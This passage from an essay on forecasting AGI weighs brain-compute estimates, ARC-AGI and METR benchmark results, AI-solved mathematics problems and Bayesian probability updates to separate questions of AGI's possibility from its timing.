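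He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would, more likely than not, be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10 per cent. He stressed that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists don't agree on a figure.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and explains that estimates differ a hundredfold because researchers don't agree on how to count what a brain does as operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's maximum at a much higher 6.24 × 10¹⁸. Dettmers gave about 10²¹ in an earlier essay.

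An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and Epoch puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000. The table uses these figures to convert the estimates into a number of H100s and their cost.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s needed, at peak speed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of signal count | 10¹³ | a hundredth of one | $260 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $26,000 |
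| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 10 | $260,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end of signal count | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $2.6 million |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 6,200 | $160 million |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 1 million | $26 billion |

The largest data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, exceeds even the last row. This is a serious problem for the argument that hardware limits rule out AGI. Even if chips never improved again, someone could still assemble the raw arithmetic capacity that nearly all of these estimates require, and most of the estimates imply that it would be cheap.

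### What the brain leaves open

Raw arithmetic alone isn't enough, though. Carlsmith assumes computers have enough memory and bandwidth for the calculation, but Dettmers says they don't. The table also covers only running an existing system, and training one takes far more computation. Above all, somebody has to find the software. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil allowed for this by expecting hardware equal to the brain by 2020 but strong AI only in 2030.

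The brain doesn't prove that a digital computer can do what the brain does. Carlsmith assumes this is possible without arguing for it. The usual reason for believing it is that computers can simulate any known physical process to any accuracy, given enough computing power, so a detailed enough simulation of a brain should behave like one. This reasoning doesn't rule out Penrose's view that the brain uses undiscovered physics, and the simulation could require an enormous amount of computing power.

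The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating every neuron and synapse in a human brain would take a very large computing cluster, but no larger than those the biggest AI companies already own. It also mentions a 2024 model on the scale of the human brain that ran on 14,000 processors. The report's estimate covers only the core equations for neurons and synapses, and would rise if other processes in the brain turned out to matter. A model with the right number of neurons also isn't a copy of anyone's brain, because nobody has mapped the connections in a whole human brain. But as Rapaport pointed out, an AGI doesn't have to emulate a brain, and one that works by other means might need much less computing power.

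The brain's efficiency may also be hard to match, but how hard depends on which estimate of its computing speed is right. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only five times as many as a 2025 chip, while at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ it performs about 30,000 times as many.

### Is human intelligence already at a limit?

Dettmers thinks biology cannot produce a larger human brain. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he argues that her gut could not absorb enough energy for both if human brains were any bigger. He calls present human intelligence "a physical boundary that we cannot cross".

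He offers no calculation for this. If he is correct, it is a limit on brains that grow inside a mother and run on food, just as Le Conte's 50 pounds was a limit on flying machines that run on muscle. The energy available in pregnancy doesn't limit computers. The largest data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains, though that doesn't make them 50 million times as intelligent, or even as intelligent as one person.

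A limit on energy would limit intelligence only if brains already did as much thinking per joule as physics allows. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* comes close to claiming that they do. It calculates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum for that work. But this assumes that the brain does arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and erases 128 bits in every operation. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second and ten bits erased in each, the minimum is 0.00003 watts, and 3 watts is about 100,000 times that. Nobody knows the brain's computing power well enough to say that the brain is near the limit.

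People whose brains use about the same energy also differ a great deal in what they can do, so something besides energy matters. Forethought lists reasons to think that learning could be much more efficient than it is in humans. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Forethought guesses that the best possible software could learn with 10,000 to 10 billion times less computation than a person needs. It calls the work a rough research note, and a guess that spans a factor of a million shouldn't be relied on much. But even if the lower figure is a thousand times too high, the human brain would still be ten times less efficient than the best possible learner.

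The brain doesn't show how far a machine could go beyond human level, just as birds didn't show whether an aeroplane could carry a passenger. Dettmers's other argument, that each improvement needs exponentially more resources than the last, may well mean that intelligence far above ours would need more resources than anyone could supply. A more modest superiority would need no new discovery. If one machine could do a skilled person's intellectual work, a second set of the same chips could run a copy of it, and both could work without sleep.

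## What evidence should move AGI between the categories

The existence of the human brain does not establish whether a digital computer can have general intelligence, or how long engineers would need to build one that does. New evidence about AI may bear on possibility (p), timing (F(T)), or both, and a forecaster has to decide which before changing her estimate.

### A ladder of evidence

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

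| Evidence | Earlier example | Possibility | Timing | For AGI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working system | The Wright Flyer | Settles it | Settles it | Only under loose definitions |
| An existence proof in nature | Birds, radium | Strong | Hardly any | The human brain |
| A partial system that improves with known inputs | Quantum error correction | Moderate | Strong | Language models |
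| A named obstacle overcome | The neutron counts of 1939 | Depends on the obstacle | Moderate | Unfamiliar puzzles, research mathematics |
| A trend | Lighter steam engines | Weak | Moderate | Length of tasks AI can do |
| Expert opinion | Murphy's survey | Weak, unless the expert names a law | Weak | Forecasts from 2027 to never |
| An analogy | Squaring the circle | Hardly any | Hardly any | "They said that about flight" |

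The order is rough, since the neutron counts were better evidence for a reactor than many partial systems would have been. A trend ranks below a partial system because a trend alone doesn't show what sustains it. Quantinuum's team knew that larger codes should reduce errors and could check by how much. AI developers know that more computing and training improve language models, but nobody knows how much of either is needed to reach AGI.

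### The ARC-AGI-2 case

A forum post from April 2025 predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. Its first reason was that AI models did very badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The post listed scores of 0.0 per cent for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini. The best newer models scored less than 5 per cent.

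By the end of 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for a commercial model and 54 per cent for a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A high score does not require a giant data centre. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 the year before, and that the winning programs can run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22 per cent with an openly available model, running for twelve hours on four graphics chips.

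Given these scores, the post's first reason no longer holds, and neither does its inference that a row of zeros meant slow progress. A model can improve a great deal while its score stays near zero. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time solves 0.6 per cent of such puzzles. At 90 per cent per step it solves 35 per cent, and at 99.5 per cent it solves 95 per cent.

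The zeros were weak evidence even in 2025. As one participant in the discussion pointed out, the test was only a few weeks old and its designers had selected tasks that existing models found hard. Scores on such a test start near zero whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

The prediction still stands, because nobody can score it before 2030. The high scores don't affect the post's other reasons, such as slow progress in robotics and little visible effect on productivity. The author also said in advance that no score on ARC-AGI-2, even 100 per cent, would show that a system was AGI, so repeating this now isn't moving the goalposts.

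But the author had also said that a high score would show some progress towards AGI, so it should count as some evidence. Suppose the chance of a solution by the end of 2026 was 90 per cent if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 45 per cent if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who gave AGI by 2030 a 5 per cent chance should raise that to about 10 per cent.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

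ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a system in a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best score by any leading model was at first 0.50 per cent.

Some of that failure came from the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two settings that let its model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official software.

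ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's September model. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which requires the model to decide what to write in its notes, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserves its hidden reasoning. Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best score in March.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. With the second setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

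That bears directly on a different obstacle, raised in another forum post in late 2025, which argued that AI learns far too slowly to be general. Its example was AlphaStar, a program that practised the strategy game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A human professional needs at most about 23 years of play, even on absurdly generous assumptions, so the program took over 2,500 times as long.

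In the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra needed less practice than a typical person. It had an enormous amount of earlier training, but people don't start from nothing either. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize gives for not calling the model AGI. So the result shows that the model has overcome the obstacle for short, well-defined tasks, but not that it can learn a job over several months.

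### Task lengths

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, mostly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

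The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as people ordinarily differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which puts the latest one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This hardly matters for a forecast, because at the current rate the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

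A bigger worry is that equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart needn't be equal steps towards AGI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

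Models look much less capable at work inside AI companies than on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation of METR's trend implied 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Flawed tasks may explain some of this gap. If 15 per cent of the tasks people give an AI system are impossible or badly specified, it must succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam considers this objection, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain that way.

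The timing depends heavily on the starting point. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 22 months. Starting from 12 minutes, they would take four years, and Naam argues that the real-world figure is growing more slowly than the benchmark. Neither calculation gives a date for AGI, since a system could do year-long software projects and still be poor at other work. The calculations also have little bearing on p.

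### Research mathematics

Another objection in the late-2025 post was that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Later events have contradicted this objection more than any other. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. Under the conjecture, every network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

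An AI solving an open problem is better evidence than a high benchmark score because nobody had an answer that could have leaked into the training data. It is also evidence, though not proof, that AGI is possible, because it refutes the old claim that no computer could be creative in mathematics.

Mathematics is unusual, however, because a computer can check a finished proof. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on several measures since 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

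### What still lags

METR has tested models on some of those tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reliability is uneven even in AI companies' own line of work. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Models also give wrong answers when they could decline to answer. In Artificial Analysis's tests, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*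 (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 59 per cent of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly.

For physical work, Artificial Analysis has a preliminary test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with a score of 79. The firm is adding harder tasks, and a good score on the current ones falls far short of showing that a robot could take over a plumber's job.

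Learning on the job is the hardest gap to measure. A released model normally keeps the same internal settings however long it works for someone, so it has to rely on notes. While playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's system kept notes of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code in files that it could reread later, and it scored 75.56 per cent without any training on the test games. Whether notes can replace what an employee learns in a year is still unclear.

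### An update in full

Suppose that in spring 2025 a forecaster defined AGI as a digital computer system that can do almost all the intellectual work of skilled professionals, including learning a new job. She gave a 10 per cent chance that such a system is impossible, 60 per cent that it is possible but won't arrive before 2037, and 30 per cent that it will arrive by the end of 2036.

The multipliers in the table are likelihood ratios relative to "distant". They are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different values.

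| Evidence | Impossible | Distant | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Puzzle scores and task lengths (× 0.8, 1, 3) | 8 | 60 | 90 |
| Research mathematics (× 0.5, 1, 2) | 4 | 60 | 180 |
| Poor judgement and reliability (× 1, 1, 0.75) | 4 | 60 | 135 |
| Final percentages | 2 | 30 | 68 |

On these assumptions, rapid progress on puzzles and long tasks is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is distant. This progress counts only slightly against impossibility, because a machine could be excellent at puzzles and still hit a barrier elsewhere. Progress in mathematics counts more strongly against impossibility, because so many people had expected the barrier to be there. The weaknesses count only a little against an early date, because they would be unsurprising ten years before AGI.

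Puzzle scores and task lengths share a row because the same improvements in the same models produced both. Treating them as independent would apply their multipliers twice and raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 68 to about 87 per cent.

A reader who thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of general intelligence can leave that row out. If she still counts the mathematics, she ends with a 41 per cent probability that AGI arrives by 2036 and a probability of just under 5 per cent that it is impossible. If she also dismisses the mathematics, as another task with checkable answers, her probability of arrival by 2036 is 24 per cent, which is lower than when she started, and her probability of impossibility is 11 per cent.

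That last result should make her suspicious. She has rejected the tests AI did well on and kept the ones it did badly on, and METR's judgement tasks are benchmarks too. OpenAI's records of real work are a fairer basis for her doubts.

In all these versions, p stays between about 89 and 98 per cent, while the chance of an early date varies from 24 to 68 per cent. Most of the dispute about the evidence of 2026 is therefore about timing.

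### Has AGI already arrived?

Early in 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from computer science and linguistics, argued in Nature that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their case. They informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They point out that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour alone, and that current models provide more evidence of it than we normally demand of a person.

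Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence requires a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also deny that it requires goals of one's own, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. They don't count slow learning against it either, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who needed one.

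The chess reply works for a fixed skill but less well for a job that keeps changing, because someone who needs ten years to adapt will never do that job well.

Several readers of Daily Nous objected. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling a body, so it is odd to call the demand for a body a human-centred bias. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively, in which case language models could not have it even in principle. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that intelligence can't consist of behaviour, using the old example of a gigantic table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. The table would behave perfectly without understanding anything.

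Maudlin's lookup table is a good argument about the meaning of "intelligence", but a forecaster can mostly ignore it. With 30 symbols there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, far too few to store a reply to each. Any real machine that replies sensibly must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. An employer or a regulator also cares whether the machine can do the work, rather than whether it counts as intelligent.

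Those who say that current methods can't reach AGI usually accept that some other method could. Like Dreyfus's tree analogy, their claim is about the method, so it belongs under timing. It could still be right. The obstacles its supporters named in 2025 have held up poorly, but continual learning remains unsolved, and a problem of that kind might take one paper to solve or thirty years.

Others think the term "AGI" is too vague to put in any category. In the Daily Nous discussion, Patrick Gamez remarked that there is "something shifty about all characterizations of intelligence". Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary. The term is vague, but choosing a definition removes the vagueness.

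| What AGI has to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Almost any cognitive task, without a body or its own goals (Chen and colleagues) | Already here, by their account |
| Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not established, despite ARC-AGI-3 |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Unsettled |
| Physical work as well (Dettmers) | Still distant |

On the third row, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on a puzzle score, which isn't the standard in its charter.

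Switching from the definition in the table's first row to the one in its last turns AGI from an existing technology into a distant one, although no machine has changed. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake, keeping the category while changing the claim. For example, a critic might have said in 2025 that machines could never solve unfamiliar puzzles, and now say that real intelligence needs a body. The critic still uses the word "impossible", but for a different claim. Writing down the definition and the result that would count as evidence, before the result comes in, guards against both mistakes. ARC Prize did this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, stating that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

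### What should move someone the other way

A theorem about realistic learners would be a good reason to raise the probability that AGI is impossible. It would have to close the gaps in the Ingenia theorem by covering the data people actually produce and showing how much computation is needed at the relevant problem size.

The other good reason would be a limit derived from a law of nature. Since brains run on about 20 watts, such a limit could rule out only some kinds of machine, such as digital computers. It would become more plausible if neuroscientists found that nerve cells depend on a process that computers can't simulate. For example, if careful simulations of a small animal's whole nervous system kept failing, even though they included every connection and all the known physics, that would be evidence for Penrose's view.

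A long plateau despite rising investment should instead make it more probable that AGI is distant. Suppose task lengths and performance at real work do not improve for five years while the computing used in training grows fivefold a year, more than 3,000-fold in all. Say the chance of this is 5 per cent if AGI is coming by 2036, and 50 per cent if it is either distant or impossible. The forecaster who ended the update at 2 per cent for impossible, 30 for distant and 68 for AGI by 2036 should then move to about 5, 77 and 17. Nearly all the lost probability goes to "distant", because "impossible" started so low and the plateau is equally likely under both.

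A plateau after investors had stopped paying would mean much less, since it would show only what happens when the inputs stop growing.

### AI far beyond human level

Nature offers no existence proof for AI that would far outperform the best human teams at nearly all intellectual work. But narrow systems have long been far better than people at arithmetic and chess, which shows that human ability isn't a general ceiling. The known physical limits on computing are also too high to impose such a ceiling.

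However, performance on some tasks has a limit. If errors in a weather forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only ten days, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. The phrase "far beyond human level" therefore needs a list of the tasks it covers, even more than "AGI" does.

The main evidence on timing is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check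 much of this.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by moving their forecasts forward. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. The definition is testable, but the forecast is expert opinion about timing and deserves modest weight.

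Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, long-standing critics of the AI industry, think talk of superintelligence is hype. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argued in September 2026 that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked and that its celebrated hacking feats mostly exposed poor security. They may well be right about security, but their claim about mathematics became much harder to defend in October, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

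A better reason for caution is that the slowest part of research limits how fast the whole can go. If AI made 90 per cent of the work instantaneous and the other 10 per cent took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had an automated "research intern" by September, but that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. METR found models weakest at tasks of this kind. If METR's staff start to find AI-designed tests useful, a forecaster should give that more weight than another perfect score on a puzzle.
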